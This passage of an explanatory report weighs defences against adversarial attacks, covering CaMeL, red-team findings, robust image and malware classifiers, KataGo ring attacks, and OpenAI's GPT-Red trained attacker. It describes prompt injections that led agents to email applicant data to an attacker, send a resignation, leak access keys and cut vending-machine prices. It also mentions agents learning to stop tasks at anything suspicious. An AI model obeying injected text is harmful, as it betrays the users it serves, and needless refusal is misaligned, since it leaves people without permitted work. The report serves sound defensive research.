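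2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line requires understanding the email, the interpreter passes the text to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) refers to these labels as "Sources" and "Readers". The address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted.
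5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the security policy. If the address is on the user's list of trusted contacts, it sends the reminder. Otherwise it asks the user.

Instructions hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never receives them. This protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is or how well the model was trained.

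The last two steps fix a weakness in an earlier design by Willison, which had the two models but not the labels. In that design, an attacker could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the program would then send Bob's message to the attacker.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents, with one agent handing out work to the others. Across five models, each tested on 949 attacked tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it.

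The models behind this average differed widely. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against the newer GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that better models make CaMeL unnecessary, since stronger attacks adapted to the model might still work. CaMeL's main advantage over a well-trained model is its guarantee, and a test with fixed attacks can't measure the value of that guarantee.

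The remaining 0.2% also matters because it comes from a gap in the guarantee. In one experiment, three agents were all using CaMeL correctly. The user asked the coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinator got the records from the database agent and pasted a summary into its request to the messaging agent. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database, and it ended up in the summary. The messaging agent treated everything in the request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

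Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter that keeps anything a tool returns out of the instruction channel. After this change, no attack in their test succeeded. An operator who buys several individually secure agents and connects them without these protections doesn't get a secure system.

### What NVIDIA's testers found

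NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes the results of six months of attacks on agents by the company's red team in 2026. The exploitable agents usually shared the same failures. Unauthorised people could talk to the agent, its tools could run any code, nothing limited its outgoing connections, or it could read passwords and access keys in plain text.

The most common defence was a written instruction telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging its inputs or outputs. The testers regularly defeated both, often just by saying that they were administrators or were debugging the system. NVIDIA concludes that operators should rely first on fixed controls outside the model and use the model's judgement as an additional layer.

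These findings show which mistakes are common among the agents NVIDIA examined. They are weaker evidence about adversarial training, because NVIDIA doesn't give the number of agents or the success rate of each attack, and it doesn't compare models with and without adversarial training. A well-trained model might have done quite differently from a poorly trained one behind the same weak controls.

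One observation supports keeping some protection in the model. Where the operator had properly restricted outgoing connections, the testers could attack only by conversing with the agent. They had to get round filters on its answers and start again whenever it began refusing, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. They still persuaded some agents to reveal access keys in the chat, so neither the connection limits nor the model's own protection was enough while the agent had access to the keys.

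### The cost to usefulness

All of these limits prevent the agent from doing some things its user wants. In the industrial maintenance tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues used, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may shrink as models get better at planning. Separating the channels between agents lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average.

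The loss is larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen after every click, but CaMeL has to plan before it sees anything. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program covering every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice or a page that fails to load. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. Leading models kept at most 57% of their usual performance.

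Even then, an attacker could influence which branch the program took. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan allowed for cookie notices, so the agent was still following it when it clicked on the advertisement and went to a site the attacker controlled. CaMeL's data labels offer little help here, because it's hard to write a policy that separates safe clicks from dangerous ones by their position on the screen.

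CaMeL can't handle a request such as "do what my manager asks in this email", where the email has to determine the actions, and neither can a model trained to ignore instructions in data. A designer could have the user approve each step, but then the agent saves the user much less work.

People who propose these restrictions generally accept that they make agents less capable. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes researchers who catalogued secure agent designs and say that their designs deliberately stop agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". The programmer who proposed lowering a model's privileges to those of the text's author acknowledged, according to The Record, that this would "massively limit" what agents can do.

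Whether these limits make an agent too much less useful depends on its job. A company can probably live with an invoice agent that pauses before signing a new contract. The limits are a bigger problem for a general personal assistant, which people want because it can read anything and act on it. Competition may push companies to remove the limits from such assistants, whose security will then depend more on how well the model resists attack.

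### Systems with no outer layer

Limiting an agent's actions helps when the system can block the harmful action. But a malware detector's output is itself the decision to let a file through, so the detector has already failed once it calls a malicious file harmless. The computer may have other protections, such as restrictions on what programs can do, but people install a detector because those protections aren't enough. For this reason, Raff and colleagues, who oppose robust models for most companies, make an exception for Cylance.

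Some language-model systems are in the same position, such as the résumé scorer that an applicant tries to fool with hidden text. CaMeL would stop that text from sending email or opening other files. But the quarantined model still has to read the résumé and return a score, which the hidden text can raise. The interpreter would label every applicant's score as untrusted, so the label wouldn't show which scores had been manipulated. The employer can check the scores by hand or try to make the model harder to fool.

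Removing a model's access to tools like email doesn't help against jailbreaks that produce dangerous text, such as instructions for making a weapon, because the text itself is harmful. The developer can filter the output, but the filter is usually another model that an attacker can try to fool.

The case for putting other defences first is strong for agents that act through tools but weak for systems whose main output is a judgement, so a single rule for all AI systems would be wrong for one of these groups.

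### Using both

A developer can train a model to resist attacks while the operator limits its access. Meta recommends several layers of defence for the highest-risk uses because any one of them may fail. Suppose a trained model obeys one injected instruction in 20, and the controls around it miss one harmful action in 10. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 200 does damage. In practice they may not be. A user who has watched an agent behave well for months may approve its requests less carefully, so a better-trained model could weaken the check meant to catch its mistakes.

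Security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US have also jointly recommended layered defences and strict access controls, with agents ideally confined to low-risk tasks, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the NCSC's summary of that advice, which is that an agent whose actions an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment". In August 2026 the NCSC again urged sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

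The two kinds of defence are also the responsibility of different companies. A business that rents a model can't retrain it, but can decide which files the model may read and which actions need approval. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that CaMeL works without access to the model's internals. A law that required only adversarial training would place no duty on a business that connected a rented model to its payroll, even though that business decides how much an attacker could steal.

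## Does it hold against new attacks? Image, malware and game-playing systems

Systems with no outer layer of defence, such as malware detectors, rely on the model itself to resist attack. Adversarial training usually protects well against the attacks used in training. The case for making it compulsory depends partly on how well it protects against other attacks. Researchers have studied this question longest in image classifiers.

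### Progress on CIFAR-10

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network labelled 45.8% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Three years later, other researchers published AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and is now the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. The perturbation budget is the same as in 2017, ε = 8/255. Under AutoAttack, the 2017 network labels 44.04% of pictures correctly, so a stronger attack that its developers had never seen lowered its accuracy by less than two percentage points. An ordinary network on the leaderboard labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones.

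Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the network that led the leaderboard in April 2026, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It correctly labels 73.71% of attacked pictures and 93.68% of unaltered ones. Progress has slowed. The best entry from 2020 reached 65.87% on attacked pictures, about 22 points above the 2017 network, and the next four years added only about 8 points. Even on CIFAR-10, an easy task, the leading network still mislabels about one attacked picture in four.

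### Changes of a different kind

All the RobustBench figures above are for an attacker who can change each pixel only slightly. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, gave the attacker a choice of methods. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, half the RobustBench limit, and it classified 71.0% of attacked pictures correctly.

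Robust accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each picture, between that attack and one that limits only the total change, so that a few pixels can change a lot. It fell to 8.7% when the alternative was instead to rotate the picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that for some tasks no classifier can resist two kinds of attack at once. In their example, a classifier has to predict whether a label is +1 or −1. It gets one strong clue, a number that usually equals the label, and many weak ones, noisy numbers that lean very slightly towards it.

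Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each with an average of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. When the label is +1, their sum has an average of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, so it has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time. Two attackers could try to mislead the classifier:

- One may change every number by up to 0.06. This moves the average of the sum from 300 to −300 but hardly affects the strong clue.
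- The other may change the numbers by a total of 2. This is enough to flip the strong clue from +1 to −1, but it moves the sum of the weak clues by at most 2.

A classifier can resist small changes to all the numbers by using the strong clue, or a large change to a single number by using the sum. Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier's error rates under these two attacks average at least 50%, the error rate of always giving the same answer.

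Real pictures are less extreme, and training on several kinds of attack does help. A CIFAR-10 network trained against both small pixel changes and rotations classified 65.7% of pictures correctly when the attacker could use either one. But when the attacker combined a weaker version of each in the same picture, accuracy fell to 56.0%. A developer therefore has to anticipate combinations of attacks as well as each attack on its own.

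### Larger changes, stickers and fog

An adversarially trained network may learn a defence that works only inside the perturbation budget. Tramèr and Boneh found an example in a network that reads handwritten digits. Most pixels in these images are black, with a value of zero. The network had learned to ignore any pixel value below the budget, ε, so an attacker who stayed within it could not make a black pixel register. Under that attack, the network got 91.4% of digits right. When the attacker could also use two other kinds of change, which allow larger shifts in fewer pixels, the network got 6.8% right.

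A sticker on a road sign is this kind of change. A sticker covering 5% of a CIFAR-10 picture would alter about 150 of its 3,072 numbers, many by far more than 8/255. Tramèr and Boneh's attack on total change could alter only about eight numbers by the full range, so training against it wouldn't cover the sticker either. Their experiments used digital changes, so they don't show how often a real sticker would succeed, but they give no reason to expect that training against faint pixel changes would stop one. A carmaker would need to train on pictures of signs with stickers, taken from the distances and angles at which a car approaches them.

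Adversarial training can even make a classifier worse at handling unintended changes to an image, such as fog. *RobustBench*, the leaderboard's documentation by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, reports that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 74.4% of images correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many types of damage, such as blur and noise. But the maker of a road-sign reader would still have reason to worry about the fog result, because drivers encounter fog much more often than attackers.

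### Is there a limit for image classifiers?

A possible explanation for the slow progress on CIFAR-10 is that researchers have used networks and training sets that are too small. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training networks of eight sizes, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million artificial pictures. They then fitted a formula to the results. With artificial pictures as good as real ones, it is:

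L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. A, B, E, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. A bigger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither affects E. The fitted value of E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, so the formula predicts that this method will level off there, however large the network and training set.

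Even matching human performance looks impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ calculations, up to a billion times as many as their best network needed.

They also examined the remaining errors. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, tried to label those altered pictures. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 were invalid because the attack had changed what they showed. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, one picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to people.

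Assuming people would label all the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the limit calculated from the formula. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The invalid pictures therefore explain part of the network's shortfall from 100%, but it still trails people by about 17 percentage points on pictures that remain recognisable.

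The two limits are strikingly close, but neither is precise. The formula extrapolates far beyond any experiment and is based on one family of networks and one set of small pictures. The human study had only three participants, all from the research team. Still, the invalid pictures matter for performance standards. A pass mark of 95% on this test would probably be impossible to meet, because the budget is large enough to turn some pictures into something else. A standard would need a smaller budget or a test without the pictures that people can no longer recognise.

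### Why malware is different

An attacker can change any pixel in an image and still have an image, but changes to a malicious program must leave it able to run and do its harm.

Many Android malware detectors analyse a long list of yes-or-no features rather than the whole program. The features include whether the app asks to read text messages, which system functions it calls and which internet addresses it contains. A developer can attack this list much as PGD attacks pixels, by switching whichever features most reduce the detector's malware score. But the resulting list may not match any working program. Switching off "sends text messages" might mean deleting the code that steals the victim's money, and adding a harmless function may bring in other code that switches on further features. Researchers call this the inverse mapping problem.

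Attacks on feature lists are popular for training because they are fast. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that a standard attack on the features of Windows malware took 0.002 seconds per example, while an attack that altered the files themselves and kept them working took 45 seconds. They asked whether training on the fast, unrealistic examples would protect a model against realistic attacks.

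The answer depended on the task. One task was detecting traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. None of the adversarial training examples described possible traffic, because they broke rules such as the one that total bytes must equal the number of connections multiplied by the bytes per connection. Training on them still raised the detectors' robust accuracy against a realistic attack to 100% on all three datasets, from 0%, 71% and 85%.

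For Windows malware, the unrealistic examples brought little or no benefit, however many the developer used. They helped a text classifier somewhat. On a set of offensive and inoffensive tweets, training on misspelled words raised the classifier's robust accuracy from 11.6% to 19.2% against an attack that swaps in synonyms. Training on the synonym attack itself raised it to 43.2%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing how the attacks change an example. In the botnet data, the unrealistic attack moved the features in almost the same direction as the realistic one, so a model that learned to resist one also learned to resist the other. In the malware data, the two attacks moved the features in different directions, and the unrealistic one moved them less. The explanation is useful but hard to apply in advance, because a developer needs some realistic attacks to make the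 comparison.

### Training malware detectors on realistic attacks

A developer can avoid the inverse mapping problem by training on programs that an attacker could actually build. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, did this for seven Android malware detectors, using about 225,000 apps from Google Play. Their simulated attacker adds code fragments from harmless apps to a malicious one. This removes nothing the malware needs, so the malware still works.

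The program REPLICANT learns by trial and error which fragments to add and when to test the result on the detector. It practises on a substitute detector, then attacks the real target, which outputs only whether an app is classified as malicious. Across all combinations of substitute and target, REPLICANT got 78.8% of malicious apps past the detector within 20 attempts.

To harden the detectors, McFadden and colleagues gave REPLICANT full access to each one. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new attacker, collected the altered apps that evaded the detector, and retrained the detector on them. Before this training, an attacker with full access evaded the detectors almost every time. After the 15 rounds, new REPLICANT attackers succeeded 9.9% of the time on average. A different attack called APG, which was not used in training, succeeded 16.3% of the time on average, but 51.2% of the time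 against one of the seven detectors.

The protection depended heavily on which attack was used in training. APG always picks the fragment that lowers the detector's malware score most, so it keeps returning to the same few fragments. Detectors trained against APG still let REPLICANT through 62.4% of the time. REPLICANT tries many combinations while learning, and McFadden and colleagues attribute the broader protection from training against it to that variety.

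All of these attackers chose from the same list of code fragments as the defender, so McFadden and colleagues also tested detectors trained against only half of the list. An attacker limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time. Access to the full list raised the success rate to 91.3%, even though the added fragments were of the same general kind and the attacker used the same method to choose them. A real attacker can get new fragments by downloading more apps.

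Routine maintenance can weaken the protection too. Detectors need regular retraining because malware and legitimate apps change over time. When McFadden and colleagues updated the hardened detectors every month with ordinary new apps, the average success rate of an attacker with full access rose from 0.1% to 19.4% over three years. Adding newly altered malware to each update kept the rate at 0.6%. The attackers never adapted after their original training, so the low rate is evidence only that these updates preserved robustness against old attacks. Still, a rule that required adversarial training only before release would not address this decline.

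Attackers can exploit the same weakness in widely used products. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that Gmail's malware classifier depends partly on a single neural network, and that adversarial examples made on other networks can fool it. Fairly simple defences made the classifier 75% more robust, even against an attacker with enough computing power to train similar networks.

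### Why Go should have been easy

A Go program has several advantages over an image classifier or a malware detector. The best programs play far better than any human. An attacker can only make legal moves, and the rules determine who has won, so nobody has to decide whether an altered input should keep its original label. Resisting an opponent's tricks is also part of playing well, so there should be no basic conflict between ordinary skill and robustness.

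In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacking program gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring and loses it. The attacking program won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, even though it otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. People can learn to carry out the attack and to defend against it.

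KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. KataGo gradually became immune to the original attacker. After the researchers trained the attacker further against the new version, the attacker won 47% of 400 games.

### Three defences in Go

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the problem. The attackers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but did not have its parameters. The results depend on how much KataGo searches before each move, measured in "visits". A version with 64 visits already plays better than any human.

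The simplest defence was the one KataGo's developer was already using, and Tseng and colleagues tested it after much more training. The December 2023 version never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker beat it 65% of the time with a slightly different ring. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and cannot legally recapture when it needs to. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo had 512 visits, after using 6% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. The developer added examples of both attacks to the training games, but another attacker then beat the May 2024 version with a larger ring.

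For the next defence, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. During its training, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of these games at 256 visits, and it could usually still beat the earlier attackers. But the attacker from the last round still won 42% of games at a very high search level. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. This attacker found another version of the ring attack.

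The remaining defence was a different type of neural network. KataGo's network processes the board in small patches, and its developer suspected this made it bad at judging large rings. Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program on a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program lost most of its games to a retrained ring attacker, and even the original attacker beat it occasionally.

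| Defence | Attack | KataGo's or the new program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 version) | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on chosen positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on chosen positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Training on chosen positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last round's ring | 65,536 | 42% |
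| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training stopped helping it, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended program at high search levels. But one attacker's failure is little reassurance to a defender, because another, using about a quarter of the defended program's computing power, won 42% of games even when that program searched far more.

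The failures are surprising because most of the new attacks were very similar to the old ones. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but a human who understood one could handle the others with little extra effort. KataGo apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule for when a ring is in danger. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be responsible, since a program that practises against copies of itself rarely meets an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.

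### What makes the protection last

Adversarial training held up best against attackers who stayed within limits that the developer had specified and could search well. The per-pixel budget for CIFAR-10 defines which pictures the attacker may produce, and PGD is good at finding the ones that fool the network, which is why AutoAttack gained so little on the 2017 network. A real attacker, however, can make changes that exceed the budget.

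In malware, the budget is the list of code fragments, and anyone can extend it. In Go, by contrast, the attackers stayed within the rules, but there are too many possible games for training to cover more than a tiny fraction of them. The developer therefore needs both a precise threat model and a way to find a wide range of attacks within it. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them.

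A mandate to train against known attacks would still stop people who copy published methods, and it could make new attacks take more work. It would do much less against someone with the skill and money to adapt. KataGo's developer kept adding new attacks to its training for well over a year, and researchers still beat each updated version they targeted. Regular retraining is better than training once, but a regulator cannot assume from these experiments that the next attack will fail.

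## Does it hold against new attacks? Language models and AI agents

KataGo's developer could add an attack to the training games only after someone had found it. OpenAI tries to find attacks first by training a language model to attack its other models. OpenAI's results are the best published evidence that adversarial training can protect current language models against unfamiliar attacks. The main evidence against this comes from researchers who set out to break published defences and nearly always succeeded.

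### Retraining a browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. Its agent can read pages, click and type for the user, so any email, advertisement or forum post it reads could contain a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an update the company released that December, after its automated attacker found a new class of injections.

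OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many things and training makes the successful ones more likely. The attacker and the agent then take part in a loop:

1. The attacker drafts an injection with a particular goal, such as making the agent send an email that the user didn't ask for.
2. A simulator runs the agent on a task where it meets the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning.
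3. The attacker revises the injection and tests it again, several times, before submitting a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on these attacks, giving priority to the ones that still work.
5. OpenAI releases the new version and continues the search.

In one demonstration, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

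OpenAI expects to stay ahead of outside attackers partly because only it can see the agent's full reasoning. That should help it find attacks sooner, but an outsider needs only one that OpenAI has missed. The announcement is evidence that the loop works in a commercial product, but it gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how much protection the loop adds. OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved and advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Google's Gavish (2026) also expects defensive work to continue indefinitely.

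### Training attackers and defenders together

OpenAI published a much larger version of this programme in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Training it took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

GPT-Red and several defending models trained at the same time, in rounds like this:

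1. The training program picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attack and a place where GPT-Red may write, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns no reward.
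4. The defender does the task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the task.
6. Training adjusts both models.

The defender has to complete the task because a model that refused everything would be impossible to hijack and also useless.

Unlike the copies of itself that KataGo played against, GPT-Red is rewarded for finding its opponents' weaknesses. But in early experiments with only one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths. When they tested attacks that had worked on one of nine defenders against the other eight, many failed, which suggests that GPT-Red had learned to exploit weaknesses specific to each model.

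They also compared self-play with training against fixed attackers. Defenders trained by self-play improved fastest and finished with the best scores on tests not used in training. This is the clearest evidence that self-play itself helps. But it comes from a smaller model and covers only direct prompt injections, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement, reports that in a replica of a public prompt-injection competition, it found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, made the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's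 order.

### What the GPT-5.6 figures measure

OpenAI used the trained GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. The results below come from the announcement and the paper. Most of the attacks came from GPT-Red or an earlier version of it.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 | Who made the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injections | Six times fewer failures than its best model of four months earlier | Probably GPT-Red |
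| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeeded | GPT-Red |
| "Fake chain-of-thought" attacks | Under 10% succeeded, compared with over 95% against GPT-5.1 | An early version of GPT-Red discovered this type |
| New attacks in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% succeeded | GPT-Red |
| Strong attacks and whole types of task left out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% | GPT-Red |
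| Old attacks from the competition | None succeeded | Human red-teamers |

(A fake chain-of-thought attack is text that imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's conclusions for its own.)

The 0.05% figure shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red, the attacker it trained against. That is an achievement, because GPT-Red could break nearly every earlier model, but the figure doesn't show how well GPT-5.6 would resist other attackers.

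The tests on material left out of training are more informative. Wallace and colleagues sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also left some sets of tasks, and everything involving coding agents, out of training. On the hardest of these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted only a little over half of the attacks. The tests are deliberately severe, and grading errors make a score of 100% impossible on some of them. Even so, the gap between these results and 0.05% shows how much the choice of test matters.

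GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the competition, after a person corrected one grading mistake. However, these attacks were a fixed set written against other models, so their writers could not see GPT-5.6's responses and try again. GPT-Red could, and it succeeded less than 4% of the time in the competition's scenarios, which were not part of its training. That is probably the best indication of how well GPT-5.6 resists new attacks, although it still involves a familiar attacker. The test also left out OpenAI's safeguards around the model, which would presumably have stopped some of the attacks.

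OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities. The company also says it checked whether the model had started to refuse legitimate requests. GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many other ways, which may explain some of the improvement between versions.

### When the attacker can adapt

Google had already found that adversarial fine-tuning worked much better against old attacks than against adaptive ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reduced the success of attacks on Gemini by about 47% on average. The success rate of old attacks fell from 92% to 18%, but one adaptive attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time.

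*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) presents the broadest test of this kind, and is the source of the results on 12 defences that Willison reported. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, picked the method they thought most likely to break each defence. One method trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. Another kept a population of attacks and repeatedly had a language model rewrite the promising ones. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

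Three of the 12 defences relied on training the model against attacks:

- *StruQ* had stopped almost all hand-written injections in its developers' tests. The new attacks succeeded in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried.
- *Meta SecAlign* applies the SecAlign method to AI agents. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo. The adaptive search raised this to 96%.
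- *Circuit Breakers* is a defence against jailbreaks. The attacking model succeeded 100% of the time on the harmful requests in HarmBench.

Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to how the developers produced their training attacks. All three teams used simple rules or a limited search to produce them, and hoped the model would learn to resist other attacks too. Research on images had already shown that this doesn't work. Networks became meaningfully robust only when the developer searched for new attacks throughout training, as Mądry and colleagues did, and even then only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

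The defenders that GPT-Red trained against meet that condition, because GPT-Red kept changing as they improved. GPT-5.6 seems to meet it only in part, because its training attacks, though much stronger and more varied than StruQ's, came from an attacker that had already finished training against earlier models.

Other kinds of defence did no better. Two defences that mark or repeat the trusted text in the prompt failed more than 95% of the time. RPO, which adds an optimised prompt to block jailbreaks, failed 96% of the time against one attack method and 98% against another. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%. The study therefore gives no reason to replace adversarial training with a filter. It did not test CaMeL or any other design that limits what a fooled agent can do.

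The human participants were the most successful attackers. Together they succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A model trained only against an automated attacker may therefore remain vulnerable to attacks that people can find. GPT-Red has since beaten human red-teamers in OpenAI's test, but Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find types of attack that it misses.

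The competition that OpenAI copied for its tests had a similar outcome. Its organiser, Dziemian (2026), reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 red-teamers made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model.

### When more training attacks give less protection

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that collecting more successful attacks, which a developer might do to avoid the mistakes of StruQ, can backfire.

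They ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies with three attacks that weren't used in the training. The most successful of these attacks worked in 47.5% of tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and in 27.5% against the other copy.

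Those figures correspond to 19 and 11 of the 40 tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that these were hard cases, chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. The larger collection gave worse protection in three of the four settings, but outside the original setting the two collections differed by only one or two tasks, which chance could easily explain. The experiment shows that a bigger collection isn't necessarily better, and gives weaker evidence that it is often worse.

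The likely cause is repetition, because an attack program that finds a working trick can earn rewards by using it on every task. Both programs had incentives to vary their attacks, but these were based on differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist little beyond that trick.

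PIPETTE rewards the attacker for variety of method. A language model describes how each successful injection works, and the program builds a list of basic strategies from these descriptions. A new injection then earns an extra reward:

extra reward = s × (1 − E)

Here s is 1 if the injection succeeds and 0 if it fails. E is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the strategies on the list explain the injection. If the attacker rewords an old strategy, E is close to 1 and there is almost no extra reward. A successful injection that works in a new way gets almost the full amount. The program updates the list regularly and keeps the old strategies on it, so the attacker gets little extra reward for going back to them.

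By the same score, the strategies that RL-Hammer found against Qwen3-4B explained only about 0.20 of a set of unfamiliar attacks, compared with about 0.60 for PIPETTE's strategies. RL-Hammer's score also stopped rising early.

PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent gets one score for the whole task. It scores zero if it obeys the attacker, and also if it ignores the attacker but gives up before finishing the user's job. The score doesn't tell the agent which mistake it made, so it may learn to stop whenever it sees something suspicious. PIPETTE trains the agent to check whether the latest data contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also scores every token the agent writes:

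token score = log( p₊ / p₋ )

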